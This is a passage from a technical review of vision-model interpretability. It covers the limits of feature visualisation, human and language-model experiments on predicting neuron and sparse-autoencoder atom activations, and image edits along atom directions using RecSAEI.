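Whole photographs might not work for some atoms, such as one for a particular curve. A clock and a car wheel may both activate it but have little else in common, so r_same would hardly exceed r_diff. If the difference were only 0.02, an error of 0.01 in r_opt would change the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01, and a test of curve atoms that did the same might lose most layers.

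Cropping the photographs around the curve would help. For a non-local atom such as "Despair", the crop would have to include the pills and the face as well as the floor. Another option is to multiply each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the chosen unit, as VITAL can do. A path test weighted this way would give little weight to neurons that respond to the clock's numerals and would mostly compare the neurons that detect the curve.

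The result for class outputs is no substitute for such a test. A class output comes at the end of the network, so there are many layers before it where an optimised image can be processed differently from a photograph. An atom in an early layer has fewer layers before it, so its optimised images might be processed more like photographs.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The theorem concerns a problem that would remain even if every optimised image passed the path test. In the theorem, a unit is a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every possible image. A viewer learns which image gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what the two activations are. The viewer then has to predict f for other images.

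A two-pixel image is enough to show the difficulty. Let x and y be the brightness of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and take two units:

f = 0.9x + 0.1y

g = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), where both pixels are white, and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), where both are black. Perfect feature visualisations of the two units would therefore be identical. But for the image (1, 0), with only the first pixel white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A viewer who predicts 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 in both cases, and any other prediction is worse for one of the units. (In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues state that a linear function with its minimum at (0, 0) can always be recovered, but this pair is a counterexample.)

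Functions with a bend can differ even more. With a single pixel x, one unit might stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1, while another climbs steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both reach their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A viewer can achieve the same worst-case error by always predicting the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations.

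The theorem generalises this example. For any unit and any method of predicting activations from its pictures, there is a unit with the same pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the activation range on at least one image. This holds even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, that it is made of linear pieces, or that brighter pixels never lower its activation. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only under much stronger assumptions, such as that the unit's function is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

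Adding exemplars doesn't remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. Measuring across the whole range, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawn curves, is more informative.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee. It proves that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but not that training often produces one. Someone could correctly interpret most units in a real network without contradicting the theorem, and people do perform above chance in some experiments. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often networks do learn them, since answering that would require a much better theory of training.

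The theorem also counts errors on all possible images, most of which look like static. A viewer who cares only about photographs could accept large errors on static, but the predictions would then rely on an assumption about how the unit behaves on photographs. The path test gives a reason to doubt that assumption for InceptionV1's outputs.

If simple functions are easier to predict, pictures of simpler units should be easier to use. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units whose interpretability to people had been measured in an earlier experiment. They optimised images starting from photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a linear function. Units with smaller angles in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker across all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity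 was not significantly related to interpretability. They describe the evidence as very preliminary.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with other methods, including real images. Their conference poster for *Don't trust your eyes* describes its best use as generating hypotheses. They also showed that someone can build a network whose visualisations do not reflect its behaviour on photographs, so they advise against relying on the method to audit a model that someone else has trained.

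Whether an optimised image is used for exploration or confirmation depends on what the researcher does with it. For the atom that might stand for ski pants or bulky fabric, a researcher who is exploring would take an image of folds without legs as a reason to test the name "bulky fabric", while one using the image as confirmation would accept the folds as proof without further tests. To confirm the name, the researcher could collect new photographs of curtains, duvets and thin, smooth ski pants, predict which ones should activate the atom, and then measure its activations. If the ski pants activated it and the duvets didn't, the name would be wrong even if the optimised image showed clear folds.

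## Whether viewers can predict an atom's response

Prediction can test a display, just as it can test a name. If pictures explain a neuron or an atom, a person who has studied them should be able to tell which of two new images activates it more. Each answer is right or wrong, so researchers can compare displays without asking viewers how clear the pictures seem. The main experiments with human viewers date from 2020 to 2023 and used neurons from image classifiers. In more recent work, language models make the predictions, which makes it practical to test hundreds of atoms.

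### One trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the task for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested channels of InceptionV1 and defined a channel's activation for an image as its average over all positions.

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that activate a channel strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it as little as possible. Two photographs appeared in the middle, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one. The participant picked the photograph with the high activation by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also recorded their confidence. There was no time limit, and after each answer the screen showed which photograph was right. Someone who guesses gets about half of the trials right.

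The images at the sides were either exemplars or optimised images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The two in the middle were always ImageNet photographs. The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and took one from places 91 to 110 and the other from the bottom 20. They made the viewers' choice this easy to find out how much each display could help at most.

### Exemplars and optimised images

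The first experiment tested ten experts on 45 channels. The researchers had included exemplars only as a baseline, but exemplars were the better display. Participants were also more confident with them, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, varied the number of images at the sides. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

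| Images at the sides | Exemplars | Optimised images | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 people) | 92 | 82 | close to 50 |
| Nine strong and nine weak (23 people) | 91 | 72 | not tested |
| One strong (23 people) | 73 | 64 | not tested |

These percentages look higher than they should because half of all guesses are right. Suppose a viewer knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The accuracy is then:

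accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

Accuracies of 92, 82 and 64 per cent correspond to k values of 0.84, 0.64 and 0.28. A single optimised image, which is how many publications present a neuron, therefore let viewers work out the answer in only about 28 per cent of even these easy trials.

Experts did no better than other people. Results were also similar whether the researchers picked the channels at random or for their clear optimised images, so an unlucky selection doesn't explain the weak result.

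Exemplars might have an unfair advantage because they are photographs, like the two images in the middle. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how a network behaves on photographs. That seems right for this purpose, though it leaves open whether optimised images would help more with unusual inputs. Optimised images also activate a channel far more strongly than exemplars do. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation early to match the two, but the resulting images had less contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

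Accuracy differed greatly between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten experts were right with optimised images, but nine were right with exemplars. For another, these numbers were reversed. The researchers thought the harder sets of pictures were too varied to suggest one common property. They were also often surprised when participants chose correctly, and don't know how the participants did it.

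### Covering part of a photograph

A viewer can pass this test by recognising the right kind of photograph. If all nine exemplars show dogs, the viewer can choose the dog over a teapot without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. Optimised images are supposed to help because they can show an eye without the rest of the dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. One copy had the square where it lowered the channel's activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's eyes, for instance, they should choose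 the copy in which the eyes are visible.

The study recruited 323 online workers, and the two lead researchers also did the task themselves. It compared five conditions, with 50 workers in each:

- nine optimised images
- nine exemplars
- five exemplars and four optimised images
- exemplars with everything blurred except the most important square
- no images at all

Viewers who saw optimised images answered correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 67 per cent for the other three displays. People who saw no images got 60 per cent right, the only result that differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers.

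People chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63 per cent, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer area. With the displays, people scored about 4 points higher than they could have by assuming that networks respond to objects and not to plain areas such as blue sky.

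Most surprisingly, the blurred exemplars didn't help more than ordinary exemplars, even though they show which part of each photograph matters most, much as a heatmap or one of CRAFT's crops does. But the unblurred square covers about a sixth of a photograph at InceptionV1's usual input size, so it can easily include both a dog's eyes and its nose.

The second task was also harder because the two copies often differed only slightly in activation, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference. The fall from 92 to 66 or 67 per cent therefore does not show what share of the earlier answers came from recognising the kind of photograph. Viewers scored close to chance or just above it on most channels but found a few easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

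### Larger models and harder pairs

A larger network has more neurons, so each one might be less likely to respond to several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the original task on 767 neurons from nine models, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some models had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 online workers took part, and about 30 judged each neuron.

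With exemplars, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. People were slightly less accurate for the newest designs in the comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Optimised images helped less than exemplars in every model for which the researchers made them. These images helped most in InceptionV1 and in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, but exemplars still helped far more.

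These models are now several years old and don't include DINOv2 or SigLIP, so the result doesn't establish how readable current networks are. The more lasting finding came when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the models with less extreme photographs in the middle, taken from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation and the matching percentiles at the low end. They kept the same images at the sides.

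Accuracy fell sharply at the first of these steps, and with optimised images it was close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, so a viewer who understood the neuron should have little trouble with it. The researchers also checked whether the strongest photographs might form a separate group with its own cause, which would have made the harder task unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of such a group.

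Neurons that were easy to predict with extreme photographs often did not stay easy with less extreme ones. A ranking of neurons, displays or models based on easy pairs may therefore not hold for the rest of the activation range. A grid of sixteen images has the same weakness, because its images, like those in the test, come from the far end of that range.

The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons in this way would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the 32,000 atoms of the DINOv2 dictionary would cost around $115,000, and every new training run would need a new experiment.

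### A language model as the viewer

Chiaburu and colleagues replaced the person with a language model. Their autointerpretability score adapts a method from research on language models, where an atom's exemplars are pieces of text. Photographs first have to become text as well. The score for one atom takes five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch tokens and record its activations.
2. Divide each photograph into a grid of 4 by 4 squares. LLaVA writes a caption for each square that describes only its textures, shapes and colours. The program averages the atom's activations over the patches in each square.
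3. Find the ten photographs with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions from five of them, with the atom's activation in each square as a whole number from 0 to 10, and ask what the strongly activating squares have in common.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions from ten other photographs, half of them the remaining strong ones and half random. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
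5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions p and the true values t.

The last step uses Pearson's correlation, where p̄ and t̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true values, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The language model Gemma described atom 4,762 in an SAE for DINOv2 as responding to green vegetation, especially leaves and grass. Its predictions for four squares in the new photographs were 9, 8, 0 and 0, and the true values were 5, 5, 1 and 2. The correlation for these four squares is 0.98, although the predictions are off by 1 to 4, because correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the predictions, not their size. Over all 160 squares, the correlation was 0.76, one of the better results.

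The captions that Gemma saw suggest that the atom may respond to whatever surrounds the bird, not just to green vegetation. A square with a curled leaf had an activation of 6, but so did a square of blue sky with clouds, while squares showing a wing or feathers had 3. All the photographs are of birds, and green vegetation is the most common background. A language model that predicts high values for leaves and lower ones for feathers will therefore be right most of the time under either description.

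Half of the ten test photographs are random, which also makes high scores easier to get. Suppose an atom is moderately active all over photographs taken in woods and inactive elsewhere. Predictions based only on the description "woods" would separate the five strong photographs from the random ones and so correlate well with the atom's activity, even if they didn't show which squares within a photograph were more active.

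When the researchers shuffled the captions as a check, the average score for one SAE dropped from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The size of the language model mattered less. Gemma models with 4 billion and 26 billion parameters both scored 0.33, though the smallest, with 2 billion, scored 0.20.

Averages for the 27 SAEs ran from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores may be low partly because these SAEs activate so many atoms at once. In those with a ReLU encoder, about half of the 12,288 atoms were active in the average patch, and an atom that is active in half of all patches can hardly stand for one specific thing. In those that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, a fifth of the atoms were active. The SAEs for DINOv2 and CLIP described earlier use between eight and a few dozen atoms at a time. A third type, which adds atoms one by one and stopped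 at 100, had the highest averages, between 0.28 and 0.43.

### Sixteen people and two atoms

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people a simpler version of the same task to find out whether the score agrees with human judgement. Participants looked at five bird photographs with the atom's activation written on each square as 0, 1 or 2, and described what the atom responds to. They then filled in the squares of ten new photographs. Completing the task for two atoms took 25 minutes on average. The researchers kept the answers of 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those whose descriptions were missing or too vague.

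| Atom | Language model | Average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Most participants identified branches and water, as Gemma did. Predicting the activations was harder, and participants disagreed a good deal. One participant could see the difference between squares marked 0 and 1 but not between those marked 1 and 2.

The researchers also compared how well people and the language model predicted the atom's response in each photograph. The two tended to predict well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62. This is based on only 14 photographs, because the atom was inactive everywhere in the other six and no correlation could be calculated for them. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be slight or very strong.

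Both atoms stand for things that are easy to name and describe in a caption. The study gives some reason to trust a high score, but it can't show that a low score means people would fail too, and most of the atoms got low scores. An atom for a particular curve might be obvious to a person, while a caption such as "a brown and white feather pattern" would give the language model no information about the curve.

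### Neurons compared with atoms

The experiments with human viewers described so far all used neurons. Superposition gives a reason to expect atoms' responses to be easier to predict, since a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars gives the viewer two things to look for. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. A local representation gives each concept its own neuron, and a distributed one spreads each concept over many neurons, as an atom does.

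The rotation test in *Network Dissection* (2017) showed that neurons match labelled concepts better than random directions do, so a dictionary has to do better than neurons, not just better than chance. Sparsity alone isn't enough either, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful link between how rarely a neuron is active and how well people predict its response.

When the viewer is a language model, it predicts the responses of atoms modestly better than those of the vision model's own coordinates. Chiaburu and colleagues scored both on bird photographs, using DINOv2's coordinates and the atoms of a ReLU SAE trained on the same layers. In the final layer, the atoms averaged 0.35 and the coordinates 0.28. The gap was wider in layer 5, at 0.40 against 0.28, and absent in layer 2. The figures for the earlier layers are unreliable because the researchers dropped any coordinate whose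 true and predicted activations were both zero everywhere, which left the correlation undefined. In layer 2 they dropped 181 coordinates, probably out of 200, which would leave 19 for the whole layer.

### Whether cheaper measures agree

Running a language model on every atom takes time, so a quicker measure that gave the same results would be useful. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across their 27 SAEs, including the autointerpretability score and the monosemanticity score. The other five measure properties of the dictionary or its activations, such as how well the SAE reproduces the tokens, how many atoms are active, and how similar the two most similar atoms are.

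Three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, although the abstract states that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the new score. All three pairs came from the same three measures: the share of active atoms, the similarity of the closest two atoms, and the distance from each atom to the nearest real token. Two of these correlations were the opposite of what the researchers had expected. For instance, SAEs with fewer active atoms tended to contain atoms that were more alike. Neither the autointerpretability score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly with any other measure.

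The disagreement between those last two comes partly from how the monosemanticity score is calculated. Pach and colleagues' formula divides by the total weight of the image pairs, whereas the one in this comparison divides by the number of pairs, including those in which the atom is inactive. Rarely active atoms therefore score close to zero, however similar their images are. In the earlier example of 16 parrots among 1,000 images, the parrot atom's score falls from 0.9 to 0.0002, and the neuron that is always active now scores higher, at 0.003. This probably also explains why DINOv2's own coordinates had higher monosemanticity scores than the atoms but lower autointerpretability scores.

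### Which pictures lead to accurate descriptions

Captions are no longer needed because many language models accept images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, showed GPT-4.1 the images themselves and asked for a short description of each atom. They then gave GPT-4.1 the description and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the atom, and asked whether the description applied to each one. Their measure is F1, the combination of precision and recall that Klotz and colleagues used for bird attributes.

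The study tested SAEs on three kinds of image: computer-generated faces, microscope images of tumour tissue, and satellite photographs. Showing 24 activating images instead of one, with contrasting images beside them in both cases, raised F1 from 48 to 61 per cent for faces, from 64 to 68 for tissue and from 63 to 70 for satellite photographs. Most of the gain came from the first four to eight activating images.

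The best choice of images depended on the collection. For faces, strongly activating images gave the best descriptions. For the other two collections, it was better to draw at random from roughly the upper half of the activating images. The most strongly activating images, which most published grids show, gave an F1 of 64 per cent for tissue and 65 for satellite photographs, compared with 70 and 71 for the wider selection. Meissen and colleagues explain this with the example of an atom for weakly stained tissue, which may be most active on empty slides because they have little staining. A viewer who saw sixteen empty slides would not think of tissue.

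Random contrasting images, which barely activate the atom, also worked better than no contrasting images in all three collections. For faces, artificial pairs that differ mainly in the concept worked slightly better than random images, with an F1 of 67 per cent against 66, but for tissue and satellite photographs they made the descriptions worse. Glasses can be removed from a face without changing the rest of it, but it is hard to say what a satellite photograph of open water would look like without the water.

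F1 alone does not show clearly how good these descriptions are, because the score for guessing depends on how a viewer guesses. The researchers treat 50 per cent as the score for guessing, which is correct for a viewer who tosses a coin. But a viewer who says "yes" to every image has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 67 per cent. Judged by F1 alone, many of the descriptions would be no better than "this is an image". They do carry information, though, because the best method in each collection had a precision of 70 to 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always saying "yes".

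For comparison, the researchers tested directions trained to match known properties of the faces. The true names of these properties scored 88 per cent, and GPT-4.1's descriptions scored 85 to 88 per cent. So when a direction has a clear meaning, the method can produce a description that scores about as well as the true name. The lower results for atoms could mean that many atoms have no short description, or that their meaning is harder to see.

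### Right answers for the wrong reason

People and language models can predict well without knowing the correct concept. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that dogs' eyes nearly always appear together with dogs' faces. Suppose a neuron responds to eyes, but a viewer who has seen nine exemplars believes that it responds to dogs. Suppose also that in 90 of 100 easy trials, the strong photograph shows a dog and the weak one doesn't, so the viewer chooses correctly. In the other ten, the strong photograph shows a person's eyes, and the viewer guesses and gets about five right, for a total score of about 95 per cent with the wrong concept.

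A viewer can also succeed by elimination. Several participants in the 2020 experiments said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, and some used them to rule out one of the two photographs. If those images all show plain skies, the viewer can reject the photograph of a plain sky and choose the other, and may learn nothing about what activates the channel. Accuracy rose when the researchers added weakly activating images, which could mean that viewers understood the channel better or that elimination became easier.

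Random test images cause the same problem for automatic descriptions. "Green vegetation" and "the area around the bird" make the same prediction for most bird photographs, so a high score doesn't show which description is better. Photographs of birds on bare sand and of meadows without birds would help, because the two descriptions make different predictions for them. The covered photographs of 2021 came closer to such a test, though each square could hide several properties at once. Editing an image to change only one property would separate the properties more cleanly.

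## Editing a bird image along an atom's direction

Blue jays and Clark's nutcrackers both belong to the crow family, but only the jay is blue. Stevens and colleagues used this difference to test an atom of CLIP. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's CLS token to recognise the 200 bird species in the CUB collection, and it correctly labelled a photograph of a blue jay. They then selected the bird's wing and looked at exemplars for the most active atom there, which suggested the name "blue feathers". When they suppressed this atom, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker.

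Edits to images of other birds gave similar results. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" atom changed a tropical kingbird into a gray kingbird, and suppressing an atom for dark, necklace-like markings changed a Canada warbler into a Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

In these photographs, the classifier's output depends on the atoms, but a change in the predicted species can't confirm that the atoms are named correctly. A blue jay's wings also have black bars, which a nutcracker's wings lack, so suppressing an atom for barred feathers could have produced the same change.

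An output with finer categories can sometimes show that an atom's name is wrong. Stevens and colleagues also trained a classifier to label every patch of a scene from DINOv2's tokens. Suppressing a "sand" atom in all patches changed the label of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene nearly unchanged. Suppressing a "car" atom removed both the cars and a van from the labels of another scene, so "car" was probably too narrow a name.

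The researchers found these individual examples with an interactive tool and don't report how often suppression has the expected effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) ran a more controlled test on eight atoms of an aircraft classifier. Sharma set an atom's activation to zero, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions in the network's last grid, and compared the effect with that of suppressing a random atom. Sharma also passed the activations through the SAE without suppressing anything, to measure how much the SAE's own errors affect the output.

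Such controls can establish that an effect comes from the chosen atom, but they don't identify the concept the atom represents. For one of the eight atoms, the strongest patches all come from Boeing 737s and mostly show rear landing gear, sometimes engines. If suppressing this atom lowered the score for the 737, the reason could be the landing gear, the engines or anything else typical of that aircraft.

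Suppressing an atom can be useful even when its name is uncertain. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected atoms improved CLIP's performance, most effectively in the middle layers. One application was a defence against typographic attacks, in which misleading writing in an image causes a wrong classification.

### Properties that occur together

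Naming an atom is especially hard when all the photographs are alike, as in collections of birds or cars. Gu and colleagues show two atoms that are active on almost the same photographs and in the same regions. Their experiments suggest that one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Exemplars and heatmaps can't show this difference, because every photograph with the pattern has it at some density.

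To separate two such properties, a researcher needs images in which one changes and the other doesn't. Gu and colleagues try to produce them with RecSAEI (Reconstructive SAE Intervention), which edits a photograph's patch tokens and decodes the result. The viewer can compare versions of the same bird with less and more of the atom.

### The edit

For one patch, let h be the token, z the atom's activation there and w the atom itself. The edited token is:

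h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

The number γ scales the atom's contribution to the token. Setting γ = 1 leaves the token unchanged, γ = 0 removes the contribution, and γ = 2 doubles it. Negative values reverse the contribution's direction, although the SAE itself never produces a negative activation.

A simpler method would be to change z and let the SAE rebuild the whole token. But the SAE never reproduces a token perfectly, so the picture would change even with γ = 1. Suppose a token is (2.3, 1.5), and an SAE with the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives it activations of 1 and 2. The SAE's version of the token is (2.2, 1.6). Removing the second atom with the formula gives:

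(2.3, 1.5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.1)

Rebuilding the token from the first atom alone would give (1, 0), which also loses the part of the token that the SAE did not capture. Stevens and colleagues add the SAE's error back, which gives the same result as the formula.

RecSAEI edits only the patches where the atom is most active. It chooses the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the atom's total activation, but never fewer than four patches. If an atom has activations of 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 in five patches and is inactive elsewhere, the top three account for 17 of the total 20, or 85 per cent, and the program edits the fourth as well to reach the minimum.

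### From tokens to pixels

The edited tokens come from the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. They pass through the last layer, which can spread the change to other patches, and then enter a separate decoder.

This decoder comes from research on image generation. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes the basic design, in which an existing encoder stays fixed and a second vision transformer learns to reconstruct the original photograph from the encoder's patch tokens. Gu and colleagues use a decoder from a later paper, *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), which found that such encoders retain enough fine detail for reconstruction. That paper got its best results by combining several of the encoder's last layers, whereas RecSAEI's decoder receives only the final patch tokens.

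*RAE-AR* (2026), which follows the original design, lists three terms in the decoder's training loss. The first is the difference in pixel values between the reconstruction and the photograph. The second, LPIPS, compares the two images' activations in another network to measure how alike they look. The third is adversarial. A separate network learns to tell reconstructions from real photographs, and the decoder's loss falls when that network fails.

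Even without an edit, the decoder's output differs somewhat from the photograph. Gu and colleagues compare the edited images with an unedited reconstruction so that errors common to both aren't mistaken for effects of the atom.

### A white tail

In one example, the exemplars suggest that an atom is related to pale tail feathers. But the tail is also prominent in these photographs, and its pose or the bird's flight could explain the activation just as well. Photographs with low activations don't settle the question. When Gu and colleagues increase the atom's activation, the tail becomes brighter and turns white, which favours colour over the other explanations.

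The same edit can also be repeated on different photographs. Increasing one atom learned from SigLIP 2 made green plants appear in three different scenes, which suggests that the plants were due to the atom rather than to any one scene.

### Tracing CLS atoms to patches

The decoder uses only patch tokens, so it can't show an edit to the CLS token. For an atom learned from CLS tokens, Gu and colleagues first have to find patch atoms that influence it.

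They use backpropagation to find g, the gradient of the CLS atom's activation with respect to each patch token. For a patch atom w, the product q = g · w estimates how quickly the CLS atom would respond if the patch atom became more active. Each patch atom then gets a score:

σ = Σ |zq|, summed over the patches with the largest gradients

A patch atom with an activation of 10 and a q of 0.2 in a single patch has a score of 2. A patch atom with a q of 0.5 would have a stronger effect per unit, but its score is 0 if it is inactive. When the researchers ranked patch atoms by q alone, 96 per cent of the top 128 were inactive in the selected patches. The program combines the directions of the highest-scoring atoms, each weighted by its q, and moves the patch tokens along the combined direction. In one photograph, this gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

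Gu and colleagues examine three CLS atoms in detail, and the same patch atom scores highest for all three. They identify it as an "Elsewhere" atom like those in DINOv2. Its heatmap is bright on the background and seems blank on the bird, but they say the atom is also active on the bird, though more weakly, and that the colour scale hides this.

### The benchmark

Gu and colleagues used prediction, as the studies in the previous section did, to test whether edited images help people or programs understand an atom. They used four photo collections: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of a collection and an encoder, they drew 1,000 patch atoms at random from those that passed their filters, and five pairs of test images for each atom. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, had to decide which image in each pair activated the atom more.

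The pairs are harder than those in the early experiments with human viewers. The two images must be more similar in the encoder's representation than 99 per cent of random pairs, but the weaker activation must be less than 15 per cent of the stronger one. A judge therefore can't succeed just by spotting an obvious difference in subject, such as a bird in one image and a teapot in the other.

The numbers below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50. The exemplars came with heatmaps, and the same language model wrote the text descriptions after seeing the exemplars.

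| What the judge saw | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Exemplars | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Exemplars and edits | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Exemplars and low-activation images | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

For NABirds with DINOv3, adding edits to the exemplars raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while adding low-activation images raised it by 6.7. Low-activation images helped more than edits in all eight combinations of collection and encoder. They are also much easier to produce, since they need no decoder. Someone who wants to improve a grid of exemplars should probably add low-activation images first.

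Adding edits when the judge already had both kinds of photograph raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. For NABirds with DINOv3, accuracy rose by 1.8 points to 74.8 per cent. That is still only what a judge would score by identifying the right answer for about half of the pairs and guessing the rest.

The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where edits lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent without low-activation images and from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent with them. With 5,000 pairs, two independent measurements of the same accuracy would typically differ by almost one point. The 0.7-point drop could therefore be chance, as could the 0.4-point gain for ImageNet with SigLIP 2, but the 3.3-point drop is too large for that. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's varied subjects make the task easier without edits, which explains why edits might not help but not why they would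 lower accuracy. The cause may be a worse SAE, since its error on DINOv3's tokens was 115 for ImageNet and between 62 and 75 for the other collections.

The judge may also have benefited from the edits without working out the atom's concept, for instance by matching details in the edited images to the test images. A smaller experiment with 200 atoms gives some reason to suspect this. The judge, a language model, had to summarise what it had seen in one sentence and then answer using only that sentence. Adding edits to the exemplars raised accuracy from 62.9 to 64.7 per cent, but when low-activation images were also included, accuracy was 67.3 per cent without edits and 67.1 per cent with them. When the judge saw the images themselves, edits raised accuracy from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. Gu and colleagues suggest that one sentence can't hold all the information in the images. That may be true,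 but the edits still did not improve the summaries when the judge had also seen low-activation images.

The benchmark does not include edits along a random atom. If those edits helped as much, the gain would come from more pictures of the same birds, or from some other effect that doesn't depend on the atom.

### Why low-activation images help

Ten photographs of birds with white tails have many things in common, including beaks, feathers and feet. Adding photographs of birds that don't activate the atom rules out most of these properties, because those birds have them too. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 described atoms better when its input also included random images that barely activated them.

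Low-activation photographs can't separate properties that disappear together. Suppose every exemplar shows a flying bird with a white tail, and every low-activation image shows a perched bird with a dark tail. The contrast then fits both "white tail" and "flying". A photograph of a flying bird with a dark tail would separate the two, but the lowest-activation images in a collection won't necessarily include one.

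For the test only, Gu and colleagues select pairs of images that are similar overall but differ in the atom's activation. Selecting images for the explanation in the same way might give better contrasts and some of the benefits of an edit, while using only real photographs.

### Encoding the edited image again

An edited image should activate the atom more if the edit increased the atom, and less if the edit reduced it. To check this, Gu and colleagues passed the edited images back through the encoder and the SAE and compared the activations with those for the unedited reconstruction.

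The activation moved in the intended direction 64.4 per cent of the time for patch atoms and 87.0 per cent of the time for CLS atoms. The other 35.6 per cent of edits for patch atoms either left the activation unchanged or moved it the wrong way. The average rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the response was 0.71 for patch atoms and 0.93 for CLS atoms.

Editing an image along a patch atom's direction often fails to make the atom more active. If the tail turns white but the atom becomes less active, the picture doesn't support the name "white tail", however clear it looks. A careful display would show the new activation next to each edited image, as some of the CLS examples do.

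The better result for CLS atoms doesn't mean their pictures are easier to interpret. Each CLS edit combines many patch atoms that the program picks because they affect the target, whereas a patch edit uses a single direction. A combined edit may also change several visible properties at once.

The SAE may cause part of the disagreement, because the edit follows the atom's direction rather than the encoder weights that detect the atom. The SAE also keeps only a few atoms, so another atom that becomes more active in the edited image can displace the target.

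### The decoder's own habits

The rest of the disagreement may come from the decoder, which learned from the tokens of real photographs, because an edited token may not correspond to any photograph. In a cruder edit, Gu and colleagues moved the patch tokens directly along the gradient for a CLS atom, which raised the atom's activation inside the network by 342.5. After the decoder produced an image and the encoder processed it, the activation was 18.5 lower than at the start, and the image had visibly broken down. A smoother edit of the same size, built from 256 patch atoms, raised the activation by 99.8 inside the network, but only 33.9 of that increase remained after decoding and re-encoding, a loss of about two thirds.

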